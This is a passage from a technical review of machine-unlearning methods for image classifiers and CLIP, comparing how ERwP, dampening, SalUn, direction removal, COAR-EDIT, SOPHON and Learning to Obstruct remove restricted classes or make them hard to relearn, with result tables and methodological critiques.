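| Model | Accuracy on R | Prototype accuracy on R | Accuracy on U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.80 | 68.65 | 69.88 |
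| Output rows deleted | 0 | 68.65 | 72.44 |
| New network trained on the few images of U | 0 | 20.20 | 30.21 |
| Original trained for 300 more epochs on the few images of U | 0 | 48.60 | 57.81 |
| Original fine-tuned briefly on the few images of U | 66.90 | 68.45 | 70.11 |
| Original fine-tuned with R merged into one class | 13.35 | 60.25 | 65.23 |
| ERwP | 0 | 47.84 | 69.32 |
| Retrained reference | not given | 45.40 | not given |

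Brief fine-tuning on U hardly affected accuracy on R. In *CoUn*, by contrast, fine-tuning on the other classes nearly matched the retrained reference, but it used far more images. Fine-tuning on U for 300 epochs brought accuracy on R to 0%. Zheng, Chen and their co-authors offer a likely reason. Each training image raises the offset of its own class and lowers all the others, so the offset of a class that never appears in the training data keeps falling. Each decrease is proportional to the probability that the model gives the absent class, which is tiny for a well-trained model, so it takes a long time to have much effect.

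The new network trained only on the few images of U had the lowest prototype accuracy in the table, well below the reference. This was because its features were poor, as its 30.21% accuracy on U shows, not because it had removed R any better. ERwP was the only method to combine a prototype accuracy near the reference's with nearly the original accuracy on U.

The baseline that came closest to ERwP was on ResNet-20, a smaller network. Singh and colleagues trained the original model with distillation for the full 300 epochs on the few images of U. It reached 0% on R and 67.85% on U, a point better than ERwP's 66.84%, but its prototype accuracy was still 60.25%, compared with 48.06% for ERwP.

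The second table gives the results of ERwP for every dataset and network, with the original model's figure before each arrow.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy on R | Accuracy on U | Prototype accuracy on R | Reference's prototype accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 70.15 → 0 | 67.06 → 66.84 | 65.25 → 48.06 | 44.20 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 70.80 → 0 | 69.88 → 69.32 | 68.65 → 47.84 | 45.40 |
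| CIFAR-100, ResNet-164 | 79.00 → 0.74 | 76.30 → 75.65 | 76.40 → 56.23 | 51.85 |
| CUB-200, ResNet-50 | 85.20 → 0.77 | 77.37 → 75.45 | 84.69 → 48.89 | not given |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 69.76 → 0.28 | 69.76 → 69.13 | not given | not given |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.30 → 0.25 | 76.11 → 75.45 | not given | not given |
| ImageNet, MobileNet-V2 | 72.38 → 0.17 | 70.83 → 70.81 | not given | not given |

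On CIFAR-100, ERwP closed 82% to 90% of the gap in prototype accuracy between the original model and the reference. This is a good result using only a tenth of the data, and it is the paper's best evidence that the method changes the features and not just the labels.

Compared with the original model, ERwP lowers accuracy on U by at most 0.66 points outside CUB-200. This comparison is lenient, because removing R should by itself raise accuracy on U a little. Row deletion gets this benefit in full, and ERwP is 2.6 to 3.1 points worse than row deletion on CIFAR-100 and 2.2 points worse on CUB-200. These gaps are probably a better estimate of how much removing R from the features lowers accuracy on U.

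Singh and colleagues also tested removal after incremental learning. They trained a ResNet-18 on 80 CIFAR-100 classes in four successive groups of 20, then removed the first group using 25 stored images per class. Accuracy on R fell from 56.39% to 0.20%, while accuracy on U rose from 58.32% to 59.93%.

### Which parts of the method matter

Singh and colleagues trained ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, adding the terms of the loss one at a time. With only the ordinary loss on U, accuracy on R stayed at 66.50%. Adding the term that raises the loss on R cut this to 0%, but it also cut accuracy on U to 6.45%. Adding distillation restored accuracy on U to 69.32%.

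Prototype accuracy on R was 24.40% before Singh and colleagues added distillation and 47.84% after. The lower figure again reflects a ruined network. Reporting prototype accuracy on U as well could help separate removal from damage, because a drop on both R and U would mean the features had got worse in general. They report it only for R.

They then tried updating fewer of the selected weights. Prototype accuracy on R was 60.35% when they updated a quarter of them, 53.7% with half, and 47.84% with all. They concluded that their search finds the right weights, but the trend is equally consistent with the simpler explanation that changing more weights removes more. To tell the two apart, they would have had to apply the same loss to an equally large random set of weights or to the whole network, and they did neither.

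The number of restricted classes made little difference. With 5 to 40 of the 100 classes restricted, accuracy on R was 0%, and accuracy on U was never more than 0.6 points below the original. The shortage of images also mattered little. Giving ERwP the entire training set narrowed its gap to the reference in prototype accuracy only from 2.44 to 1.65 points on ResNet-56, and from 3.86 to 2.79 on ResNet-20.

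### Working with even less data

Other researchers have tried to do without one of the two groups of images. *Few-Shot Unlearning by Model Inversion* (2022) uses only images of R and reconstructs substitutes for the rest from the trained model. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it used only 3% of one digit's images (still roughly 180) to remove that digit about as well as retraining did. MNIST is much easier than CIFAR-100.

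Song and colleagues instead use 5% to 20% of the images of U and none of R. They train a second network, a generator, to turn random noise into images that the original model is very unlikely to assign to the restricted class. The images must also do little harm to U when the model trains on them for one epoch. The remaining steps are essentially impair and repair, with these images as the noise.

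With ten CIFAR-100 classes restricted and 5% of the images used, accuracy on R was 0% and accuracy on U fell from 71.49% to 67.00%. Impair and repair also reached 0% on R but kept only 63.53% on U. Song and colleagues did not include ERwP in their comparison, and it could not have run as designed without images of R. They judged the features by plotting them in two dimensions, where the forgotten class remained a tight cluster after impair and repair but scattered after their own method. Such a plot is suggestive but harder to interpret than a prototype accuracy next to the reference's.

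### The claimed speed-up

Singh and colleagues describe ERwP as about 200 times faster than retraining on ImageNet, a figure they calculated rather than timed. ERwP uses 5% of the images, so each epoch is 20 times shorter, and it runs for 10 epochs instead of 100. It therefore processes 20 × 10 = 200 times fewer images. The same calculation gives a speedup of 300 times for CIFAR-100 and 50 times for CUB-200.

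The calculation leaves out running images through the original model for distillation. It also leaves out the search for relevant weights, which on ImageNet means repeatedly zeroing part of every layer and measuring accuracy for each of 100 classes. Such preparation can take most of the time. When Song and colleagues timed their method on one CIFAR-100 class, it took 1,166 seconds, with 1,126 spent training the generator and 40 changing the classifier. Retraining took 16,198 seconds, so the method was about 14 times faster, but counting only the last step would have made it look about 400 times faster. ERwP may still be much faster than retraining, but 200 times is best read as an upper limit.

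### What Singh and colleagues did not test

Prototype accuracy is not reported for ImageNet, the largest dataset and the one used to measure the headline speed-up. The only evidence about the internal features of the ImageNet networks is a set of heat maps showing which parts of an image most influence the prediction. After ERwP, the highlighted regions scattered for images of restricted classes and stayed in place for other images. These maps depend on the output layer as well as the backbone, so they cannot show whether the backbone's features changed.

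Choosing the last classes on a list also avoids the harder question of whether removing a class harms similar classes that should be kept. In CIFAR-100's alphabetical order, the last 20 classes run from "squirrel" to "worm" and include "woman", while "man", "girl" and "boy" stay in U. The distillation term on images of R is meant to protect such similar classes, but Singh and colleagues report only the average accuracy over U, which would hardly show harm to a few of them.

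The most important omission is a test of deliberate training on R after the removal. Singh and colleagues wanted a model that behaves as though it had never seen the restricted classes, and they did not consider someone trying to restore them. Such a person would start from a strong position, because prototypes on the edited ResNet-56 recognised 47.84% of restricted images with 50 images per class and no further training. Fine-tuning might recover much more, and might do so faster than on a network that had never learned the classes. Golatkar and colleagues used relearning time to look for such leftover knowledge in 2019. An equivalent test would fine-tune the edited model and the retrained reference on the same images of R and compare how quickly each improves.

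## Finding and editing the parameters a class depends on, 2023 to 2025

Singh and colleagues chose which weights to retrain by ranking the weights' gradients on the restricted class. From 2023, several groups built whole methods around this selection step. If a class depends much more on some weights than on others, an owner who can find those weights might remove the class with a small, quick edit that hardly disturbs the rest of the network.

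Classes share many weights, especially classes that look alike, so it is hard to tell the weights that R in particular depends on from those that all classes depend on.

### Selective synaptic dampening

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, shrink some weights without further training. They measure a weight's importance by its Fisher information, which Golatkar and colleagues had used to scale their noise. Foster and colleagues compute it once over the images of R (F_R) and once over the whole training set (F_D).

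Nearly every weight has some importance for R, so setting all of those weights to zero would wreck the model. Foster and colleagues therefore change a weight w only if it matters much more for R than for the data in general:

if F_R > αF_D, replace w with βw, where β = min(λF_D/F_R, 1)

otherwise, leave w as it is

The threshold α sets how specialised a weight must be before it shrinks, and λ sets how far it shrinks. The experiments with ResNet18 on the CIFAR datasets used α = 10 and λ = 1. For example, a weight of 0.60 with F_D = 0.002 and F_R = 0.050 is 25 times as important for R as for all the data. This is over the threshold, so the weight is multiplied by β = 0.002/0.050 = 0.04 and becomes 0.024. If F_R were 0.018, the ratio would be 9 and the weight would stay at 0.60.

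Foster and colleagues chose to shrink weights rather than zero them so that a weight just over the threshold would change less than a highly specialised one. At their own settings, however, shrinking is close to zeroing. With α = 10 and λ = 1, every weight over the threshold loses more than 90% of its size, and with the values they used for faces (α = 50, λ = 0.1) it loses more than 99.8%.

The owner can compute F_D once, store it and delete the training images. Strictly, the comparison should be with U alone, but R is usually such a small part of the data that including it makes little difference.

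The table gives their results for single CIFAR-100 classes, in per cent.

| Network | Class removed | Accuracy on R | Accuracy on U |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | rocket | 80.90 → 0 | 76.27 → 74.54 |
| ResNet18 | mushroom | 80.12 → 0 | 76.28 → 75.59 |
| ResNet18 | lamp | 70.49 → 0 | 76.39 → 76.08 |
| ResNet18 | sea | 85.85 → 0 | 76.23 → 73.56 |
| ResNet18 | baby | 72.48 → 0 | 76.38 → 44.05 |
| Vision transformer | rocket | 94.70 → 0 | 88.88 → 88.90 |
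| Vision transformer | lamp | 97.22 → 36.89 | 88.84 → 89.06 |
| Vision transformer | baby | 90.19 → 0 | 88.93 → 88.59 |

Removing the class "rocket" from ResNet18 changed 1.7% of the weights. The edit itself took about nine seconds of a 120-second run, and the rest went on loading the model and measuring accuracy. Retraining took 1,805 seconds.

Removing "baby" from ResNet18 lowered average accuracy on the 99 remaining classes by 32 points. Completely losing CIFAR-100's four other classes of people would account for at most about four of those points, so the edit must have changed weights that much of the network relied on. Raising α to 20 fixed most of the problem, with accuracy on R still at 0% and accuracy on U at 72.98%.

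The vision transformer failed in the opposite way on "lamp", still recognising over a third of the lamps. Foster and colleagues had tuned the settings on only "rocket" and one group of vehicles. An owner could catch both kinds of failure by measuring accuracy, then adjust α, but this requires labelled images of U, so it would be unwise to delete all of them.

They also trained a model to recognise CIFAR-100's 20 superclasses, then used dampening to make it forget babies, a subclass of "people". A ResNet18 retrained without any pictures of babies still labelled 80.03% of them as people, because it had learned from adults and older children. The dampened model labelled 8.85% of them as people, and its accuracy on the other images fell only from 82.45% to 79.25%. This is too much forgetting for a deletion request, and it might reveal what the owner removed, but it would probably suit someone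 trying to prevent misuse.

Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023), in *Deep Unlearning*, tested dampening on ImageNet and found that it needs a fair number of images to estimate the importance of parameters. With 9,990 images of the kept classes, a vision transformer scored 0.2% on R and 79.93% on U, the latter almost its original accuracy. With 999 images, it scored 20.2% on R and 55.03% on U.

### SalUn

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, also select weights by their gradients, but they retrain the selected weights instead of shrinking them. They compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on images of R once, at the original weights, and give each weight a mask value m:

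m = 1 if |∂ℓ_R/∂w| ≥ γ, and m = 0 otherwise

Only weights with m = 1 can change afterwards. Fan and colleagues usually set the threshold γ to the median, which selects half the network's weights, or about 5.5 million of the 11 million in ResNet18.

They then give every image of R a random wrong label y′ and train the selected weights to minimise

average over R of ℓ(x, y′) + c × average over U of ℓ(x, y)

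where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss and c balances the two terms. The first term teaches the model wrong answers for R, and the second is ordinary training on U.

Unlike in dampening, the mask depends on R alone, so a weight that matters equally for every class can have a large gradient on R and be selected. Ordinary training on U then has to prevent damage to the classes being kept. Fan and colleagues trained on all the remaining training images for ten epochs to do this.

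The next table shows their results for forgetting one CIFAR-10 class with ResNet18, in per cent.

| Method | R, training images | U, training images | U, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0 | 100 | 92.47 |
| Fine-tuning on U | 68.31 | 99.92 | 94.78 |
| Raising the loss on R | 0.09 | 38.92 | 38.18 |
| Random labels, all weights | 10.67 | 99.92 | 94.52 |
| SalUn | 0.09 | 99.93 | 94.56 |

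SalUn took about two and a half minutes, compared with 42 minutes for retraining. The mask made no difference to U but cut accuracy on R from 10.67% to 0.09%. It isn't obvious why changing fewer weights should remove more of a class. This may be partly because Fan and colleagues searched for each method's learning rate separately, over different ranges.

Fan and colleagues compared their mask with a random one, a check Singh and colleagues did not run, but only for an image generator. When they used a random mask to remove "airplane", the model sometimes produced noise for airplanes and worse pictures of other classes. This supports their choice of weights for generators, and the same test would be useful for classifiers.

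Their figures for U are averages over nine classes, so harm to one similar class would hardly show.

The 0.09% is also weak evidence about the features, because SalUn relies on random labels. In 2026, Gao and colleagues used linear probes to show that random labels can cut accuracy on a class to zero while the backbone still distinguishes that class. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, also from 2026, disputes in its title that selecting salient weights is what removes a class from the features.

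### Removing directions without gradients

Kodge and colleagues edit directions instead of individual weights. A layer's input is a list of numbers, and a direction is a combination of them, such as twice the first number minus the third. A network can represent "pointed ears" as a direction even if no single number stands for it.

Their method uses no gradients and works as follows:

1. Run a small sample of images from R and another from U through the network, and record the inputs to every layer.
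2. Apply singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a table of numbers into independent directions, to each sample. This also gives the share s of the sample's total variation that lies along each direction.
3. Give every direction an importance between 0 and 1, equal to αs/((α − 1)s + 1). The matrix P_R combines the directions of R, each scaled by its importance, and P_U combines those of U.
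4. Compute P = P_R(I − P_U), where I is the identity matrix, and replace the layer's weights θ with θ(I − P)ᵀ.

The factor I − P_U protects directions that are important to U. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, the best settings were α = 10 for R and α = 100 for U. With these settings, a direction that carries 20% of the variation in R has an importance of 0.71 there. If it carries only 0.1% of the variation in U, its importance to U is 0.09, and the edit removes 0.71 × (1 − 0.09) = 0.65 of the signal along it. If it also carries 20% of the variation in U, its importance to U is 0.96, and the edit removes less than 3%.

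Some classes are harder to separate from the rest than others, so Kodge and colleagues try several pairs of α values for each class. They keep the pair that gives the highest product of the model's accuracy on U and its error rate on R.

The ImageNet experiments used about 1,500 images, 500 from the class to be removed and one from each of the other 999. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, accuracy on the removed class fell from 80.6% to 0.2%, and accuracy on the other classes fell from 80.0% to 78.5%, averaged over ten classes removed one at a time. In VGG11, an older convolutional network, accuracy fell from 72.6% to 0.6% on the removed class and from 68.6% to 66.4% on the others. Removing a class from ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy on that class from 74.3% to 0.3% and on the others from 76.6% to 73.6%, about three points below the retrained reference.

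Kodge and colleagues' method changed later layers the most, which fits the common finding that later layers hold more specific features. But editing only the later layers was not enough. In VGG11, accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class rose as more early layers were left unedited.

Kodge and colleagues also measured accuracy on similar classes separately, which few others had done. ImageNet has 118 breeds of dog. They removed "Tibetan terrier" and measured accuracy on the five classes the model most often confused with it, which for ViT-B/16 included Shih Tzu and Lhasa Apso. Accuracy on "Tibetan terrier" fell to 0% in every network.

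| Network | All classes before (%) | U after (%) | Five most confused classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 68.61 | 65.29 | 63.6 → 14.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 73.48 | 70.25 | 67.6 → 30.4 |
| ViT-L/32 | 75.00 | 73.47 | 79.2 → 54.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.01 | 78.92 | 80.8 → 54.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | 78.83 | 78.61 | 79.6 → 68.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.48 | 83.91 | 69.6 → 25.6 |

For ViT-B/16, the five classes lost an average of 26 points each, but this accounts for only 0.13 points of the fall in accuracy on U, so the edit looks precise from the averages alone. More accurate networks were not reliably better. ViT-H/14 was the most accurate of the six, and its five classes lost 44 points.

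Kodge and colleagues did not retrain an ImageNet model without the removed classes for comparison, because that would have taken too much computation. The loss of accuracy on the remaining classes is still most likely damage from the edit, since removing a class tends by itself to improve accuracy on the classes that the model confused with it.

An experiment on CIFAR-10 suggests one cause. Kodge and colleagues removed "cat" from VGG11 nine times, each time leaving a different class out of the sample of U. Accuracy on dogs fell by 13.7 points when they left out "dog", but no other class lost more than 1.7 points when it was left out. The method protects a class similar to the removed one only if the sample represents that class well enough, and on ImageNet the sample had only one image of each breed.

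*Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) cites Kodge and colleagues and also removes directions specific to the forgotten class, taking layer depth into account.

### COAR-EDIT

In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) asked what each part of a network contributes to a particular prediction. In a convolutional network, the natural parts are filters, small grids of weights that each respond to a pattern. The ImageNet version of ResNet-50 has 22,720 filters.

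The effects of switching off filters one at a time poorly predict the effect of switching off many together. Shah and colleagues instead switch off a random 5% of the filters by setting their weights to zero, and record the margin for an image, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. They repeat this 100,000 times with different random sets. They then use linear regression to give each filter a score for that image, so that the sum of the scores of the filters still on, plus a constant, is as close as possible to the margin.

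These scores are informative but far from exact. They treat the network as a simple sum of its filters, which a real network is not. For new random sets of filters, the correlation between predicted and actual margins was 0.65 on average, compared with 0.34 when Shah and colleagues scored filters by switching them off one at a time.

COAR-EDIT uses them to choose which filters to turn off. For each filter, Shah and colleagues take its scores on a few images of the target class and on a few reference images of other classes, and compute

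τ = (μ_T − μ_O) / √(σ_T²/n_T + σ_O²/n_O)

where μ is the average score, σ² the variance and n the number of images, for the target class (T) and for the others (O). This is the statistic of an ordinary t-test. It is high when a filter helps the target class consistently and helps the others much less. To make the model fail on the class, they switch off the filters with the highest τ.

The main example was removing the class "chain-link fence". Switching off eight filters, or 0.035% of the total, cut accuracy on the class from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy unchanged. Accuracy did not drop significantly on any other class. The edit also worked on sketches and other unusual versions of ImageNet images, and removing other classes gave similar results.

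This is the most precise edit of the four but also the least complete, since the model still recognised a fifth of the fences. Shah and colleagues made it to test their scores, not as a leading removal method, and they expected that combining the scores with fine-tuning would give finer edits. Although the edit involves few filters, finding them takes a great deal of computation, because the model has to process each image 100,000 times. They found they could cut this by a factor of two to five with little loss.

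### Removing a class from CLIP

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, trained on captioned images so that an image and its caption get similar lists of numbers. To classify a photograph, a user supplies possible labels, such as "dog" and "cat", and CLIP returns the one whose numbers are closest to the photograph's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training images of the classes. The labels come from the user, so CLIP has no list of classes to edit.

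Yamashita, Yamada and Shibata (2023), in *One-Shot Machine Unlearning with Mnemonic Code*, point out that deleting a row from the output layer can't work when users can write any label they like. The number of classes is then unlimited, and no row belongs to "dog". *CLIPErase* (2024) instead counts an edit as successful if a picture of a dog no longer matches the word "dog".

*Zero-Shot Class Unlearning in CLIP with Synthetic Samples* (Kravets and Namboodiri, 2024) describes a way to remove a class from CLIP without real photographs of it. The method makes artificial images by adjusting pixels until CLIP matches them strongly to the class's name. It then adds small disturbances to the images and the text, and trains CLIP's image and text networks so that their outputs for the class change as little as possible in response. This training smooths away the details that set the class apart. To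 limit damage to other classes, the method updates only the layers with the largest average gradients and stops once accuracy on the artificial images falls below a chosen level.

Artificial images are useful to the extent that they resemble what CLIP has learned about real ones. A model could fail on the artificial images and still recognise photographs, so its owner would want at least a few real images for a final check.

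*Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* (2024) reports an even smaller edit, which changes a single layer but uses real images. The test covered seven ImageNet classes, including "basketball", "castle", "revolver" and "rifle". Zero-shot accuracy on each removed class fell to 0.0%, and average accuracy on the remaining classes fell by 0.03 to 2.03 points.

That result is strong by the usual measures, but it is harder to interpret than the same result for an ordinary classifier because users can choose the labels. If the model no longer matches a photograph of a revolver to "revolver", a user might try "handgun" or "pistol".

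*Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (2025) offers better evidence because it compares unlearning with retraining. One CLIP model was trained on all of ImageNet and then had a subset of classes removed, while another was trained from scratch without that subset. Several few-shot methods performed about equally well on the two models. In two-dimensional plots of the features, images of the missing classes spread out and overlapped in both models, but formed distinct clusters in a model that had kept those classes.

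This update adds to the earlier zero-shot scores, since few-shot methods can use features that a user's labels don't pick up. It suggests that unlearning can bring CLIP close to a model trained without the classes. The classes may still be easy to teach, as they may be for any model retrained without them.

### How precise can an edit be?

The number of weights an owner changes is a poor guide to how many classes will be affected. Changing eight filters removed most of the model's ability to recognise chain-link fences, with no visible harm elsewhere. Dampening also normally changes a small part of a network, but removing "baby" this way ruined classes unrelated to people. Shah and colleagues found a likely reason by looking at the images to which individual filters contributed most. Some filters had a clear subject, such as purple flowers or watch faces, but others contributed most to images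 with no evident connection. Switching off one of these could harm a class that looks nothing like the target.

For classes that do look alike, the problem is more basic, as the formula of Kodge and colleagues shows. If a direction has an importance of 1 for U, the factor I − P_U removes it from the edit entirely. If every direction that helps to recognise a Tibetan terrier also matters for some other breed, protecting the other breeds completely would mean removing nothing. To make the model fail on the terrier, the owner has to accept some harm to similar breeds or change only the small differences between the breeds. In the second case, most of the model's information about Tibetan terriers stays in the backbone, and someone with a few photographs could probably restore the rest.

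The evidence so far is mixed on whether restricting a whole group eases this conflict, though it ought to. When Kodge and colleagues removed all five classes of a CIFAR-100 superclass from ResNet18, accuracy fell to 2.3% on R and 69.7% on U, compared with an average of 73.6% on U after removing single classes. Removing five classes takes out more directions than removing one, and the superclass has its own neighbours.

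## Making restricted classes hard to learn again, 2023 to 2024

The methods so far all aim to make a model behave as if it had never seen the restricted classes (R). This does little to prevent misuse, because such a model can still learn them.

Some researchers therefore tried to make the restricted classes (R) hard to learn. Zheng and colleagues call this "prevention of learning" and distinguish it from unlearning, the "removal of" certain classes. The owner changes a backbone before publishing it, so that later training it on R gives poor results but training it on the unrestricted classes (U) still works well.

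Resistance to relearning is also judged against a different baseline, training a new model from scratch. Anyone with enough images of R can do that without the published model, so an owner can remove at most the head start that the published model gives. Deng and colleagues therefore want fine-tuning a protected model to be at least as hard as training from scratch. They count it as a partial success for the adversary if fine-tuning the protected model gives a better result than training from scratch but a worse one than fine-tuning the unprotected model. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the head start was about 22 points of accuracy. It is probably much larger for someone with five images per class, who could hardly train a network from scratch at all.

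### Simulating the person who will train the model

The idea appeared in 2022 in work on language models, under the name "self-destructing models". The researchers altered a BERT-based model so that it largely failed to learn to identify people's gender but could still learn to classify their professions. They used meta-learning, as did the image researchers who followed.

Meta-learning, in the form used here, looks for weights that will do well after some further training, rather than weights that do well now, as ordinary training does. The best-known version is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which works through many small tasks. For each task, it copies the current weights, trains the copy briefly on a few example images, and measures the copy's loss on other images from the same task. It then adjusts the original weights so that a copy trained this way will have a lower loss. The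 resulting weights need only a few training steps to learn a new task.

Reversing the sign gives a starting point from which R is hard to learn. The owner simulates someone training the model on R, measures how well the model learns, and changes the weights so that the same training works less well next time. Simply raising the loss on R does not account for this later training, and neither does non-transferable learning, whose effect full fine-tuning undid.

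### SOPHON

Deng and colleagues named their method after an alien supercomputer that sabotages human science in the novel *The Three-Body Problem*. SOPHON minimises

−L_R(θ′) + μL_U(θ)

where θ stands for the weights to be published and θ′ for the same weights after simulated fine-tuning on R. L_R and L_U are the losses on R and on the model's original task, and μ sets the balance between them. The method alternates two steps, 800 times in the experiments:

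1. **Suppression.** Copy the model and train the copy on R for 50 steps. After each step, measure the copy's error on other images of R. Change the original weights so that the sum of these errors goes up.
2. **Reinforcement.** Train the original weights on a batch of images from the original task.

Nobody knows in advance how an adversary will fine-tune, so each simulation picks a learning rate and a batch size at random. It starts either from the whole model or from the model with a new output layer. It always uses Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the size of each weight's steps. Calculating exactly how the original weights affect the copy 50 steps later would need second derivatives, so Deng and colleagues save computation by using an approximation that ignores them.

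Raising the error on R needs some care. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the correct class's logit has size 1 − p, so it is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.99 when p is 0.01. The worse the model gets, the harder this loss pushes it. In examples that Deng and colleagues show, training diverged or produced invalid numbers. They offer two replacements:

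- Inverse cross-entropy, −log(1 − p), falls as p falls, and its gradient for the correct logit has size p. The push fades as the model approaches complete failure.
- A uniform-output loss pulls the predictions towards equal probabilities for every label, and its gradient fades as they get there.

The choice of loss also affects what the owner restricts. Inverse cross-entropy needs labels and blocks one task, so an owner could use it to make it harder to guess people's race from photographs of their faces while leaving other uses of the same photographs open. The uniform-output loss needs only the images and obstructs any classification of them.

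The main test used CAFormer, a network with about 54 million weights, trained on ImageNette. With CIFAR-10 as R, protection lowered accuracy on ImageNette from 99.6% to 96.2%. After 20 epochs of full fine-tuning, the protected model reached 15.2% on CIFAR-10. With a new output layer it reached 13.3%, and a linear probe reached 10.4%. Separate runs, also measured after 20 epochs, covered five restricted datasets, including the handwritten digits of MNIST and the house numbers of SVHN.

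| Restricted dataset | Trained from scratch | Unprotected model, fine-tuned | Protected model, fine-tuned | Protected model on ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.7 | 84.9 | 14.3 | 96.2 |
| CINIC-10 | 51.3 | 74.4 | 8.8 | 97.6 |
| STL-10 | 46.3 | 71.7 | 11.0 | 97.4 |
| MNIST | 98.4 | 99.0 | 11.8 | 97.6 |
| SVHN | 84.8 | 93.2 | 19.6 | 97.8 |

Even on MNIST, which almost any network can learn, accuracy stayed near chance. On SVHN, the fine-tuned models' accuracy was 19.6% from the first epoch to the last in every run. Since 19.6% of SVHN's test images show a 1, the model was most likely labeling every image a 1. Training had stalled completely, which fits Deng and colleagues' description of a local optimum that is hard to escape.

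A backbone can still hold information about a class when training on that class stalls. A protected model fine-tuned with a very small learning rate had 0.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 epochs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy that far below chance is possible only if the model's features still carry information about the right answer.

Protection also worked on three ResNets and VGG, an older network, keeping accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 18% or less. Smaller networks tended to lose a little more accuracy on ImageNette than CAFormer did. The unprotected ResNet-18 had no advantage over training from scratch for protection to remove, since it reached 71.5% on CIFAR-10 and training from scratch reached 72.1%.

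### How long SOPHON's protection lasts

The results above used Momentum, a standard version of gradient descent. Deng and colleagues also tried four other optimisers on CIFAR-10 and continued for another 30 epochs with the three that had begun to make progress.

| Optimiser | From scratch, 20 epochs (%) | Protected, 20 epochs (%) | Protected, 50 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2 | 10.6 | not given |
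| Nesterov | 62.6 | 10.4 | not given |
| Adagrad | 64.2 | 22.2 | 49.8 |
| Adadelta | 64.4 | 56.4 | 78.8 |
| Adam | 63.5 | 50.2 | 75.6 |

With Adam, accuracy was still 10.0% after ten epochs, and someone who stopped there would have thought the model useless. After another forty epochs, it was well above what training from scratch achieves. An unprotected model fine-tuned with Adam reached 89.9%, so the adversary had regained a little under half of the unprotected model's advantage over training from scratch. With Adadelta, the adversary regained nearly two thirds. Results with Adagrad varied widely around their average, which suggests that some runs escaped the protection and others did not.

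Adagrad, Adadelta and Adam all scale each weight's steps by the size of its recent gradients, so even tiny gradients can produce steps of a normal size. That would explain why they escape a flat region where Momentum gets stuck. SOPHON's protection failed against Adam even though its own simulations of fine-tuning used Adam. However, those simulations lasted only 50 steps, while a single epoch of the real fine-tuning took 250.

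According to Deng and colleagues, an adversary must train for about ten times as long as training from scratch takes (40 to 50 epochs rather than three or four) to reach an accuracy 10 to 13 points higher. That is a substantial burden for a very large model, but 50 epochs on CIFAR-10 takes little compute. In a summary at the end of the paper, its reviewers called any gain over training from scratch a partial success for the attacker. They also found it unclear how well the protection would hold against untested training methods.

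SOPHON's formula is also limited because it measures the loss on U only on the original task, before any fine-tuning. A backbone that resisted every kind of fine-tuning would therefore score as well as one that resisted only fine-tuning on R, even though most people download a backbone to adapt it to a new task.

### Learning to Obstruct

Zheng and colleagues measure both losses after the simulated training. Their method, Learning to Obstruct, looks for the backbone weights θ that minimise the average, over many few-shot tasks, of

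L_U(θ′) − L_R(θ′), where θ′ = F(θ)

F is a few-shot learner, such as ProtoNet, and θ′ is the weights after training. The first term favors backbones from which the learner does well on U, and the second, which is subtracted, favors those from which it does badly on R.

With ProtoNet and an ImageNet backbone, the method runs as follows:

1. Draw 20 tasks. Each has five classes, one from R and four from U. It also has two groups of images, one for training the learner and one for judging the result.
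2. For each task, copy the current weights and let the learner train the copy for 20 steps.
3. Measure the copy's loss on the judging images, separately for U and R.
4. Work out how a small change in the original weights, carried through the 20 steps, would alter L_U − L_R.
5. Add up these gradients over the 20 tasks and move the original weights a small step in the direction that lowers the total. Discard the copies.
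6. Repeat 200 times.

Each round takes 28 seconds on one graphics card, so the whole procedure takes about an hour and a half.

In each experiment, R is a single superclass. The ImageNet experiments use ten superclasses of 38 classes each: devices, mammals, dogs, structures, birds, clothing, arthropods, "matter" (mostly food), vehicles and coverings. CIFAR-100 has 20 superclasses of five classes each. Zheng and colleagues used one superclass from each dataset to tune their settings and left it out of the results.

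### Three separate sets of images

Zheng and colleagues use three separate sets of images. The owner obstructs the backbone with the first, an adversary then trains a few-shot learner on that backbone with the second, and the third is used to test the learner. They keep the sets separate because an adversary will have different images from the owner, so an obstruction that worked only on the owner's images would be useless.

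For ProtoNet and MetaOptNet, which fits a simple classifier to the features of the example images, the classes are also partly separate. The owner's set contains R and U. The learner then trains on only 70% of the classes in U and is tested on R and the other 30%. It gets one or five labelled images of each test class and has to recognise other images of those classes. This is the usual way to test few-shot learning, where the goal is to handle new classes.

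It also means that none of these tests trains the backbone on R after the obstruction. ProtoNet only computes prototypes from a few images of R. Its results are therefore evidence that the features of R got worse and stayed worse through training on U, but they don't show how the backbone would respond to training on R.

The tests with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, do provide some evidence about that. In these tests, all three sets contain every class. The owner has five images per class, the adversary has five different ones per class, and the adversary's learner trains on R and U together.

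### The drop ratio

To score an obstruction, Zheng and colleagues compare the learner's accuracy on the original backbone with its accuracy on the obstructed one. The drop ratio is

accuracy lost on R ÷ accuracy lost on U

Both losses grow as the obstruction continues, so the ratio is read at a fixed point, usually where the loss on U is closest to two percentage points. A ratio of 1 means the losses on U and R are equal.

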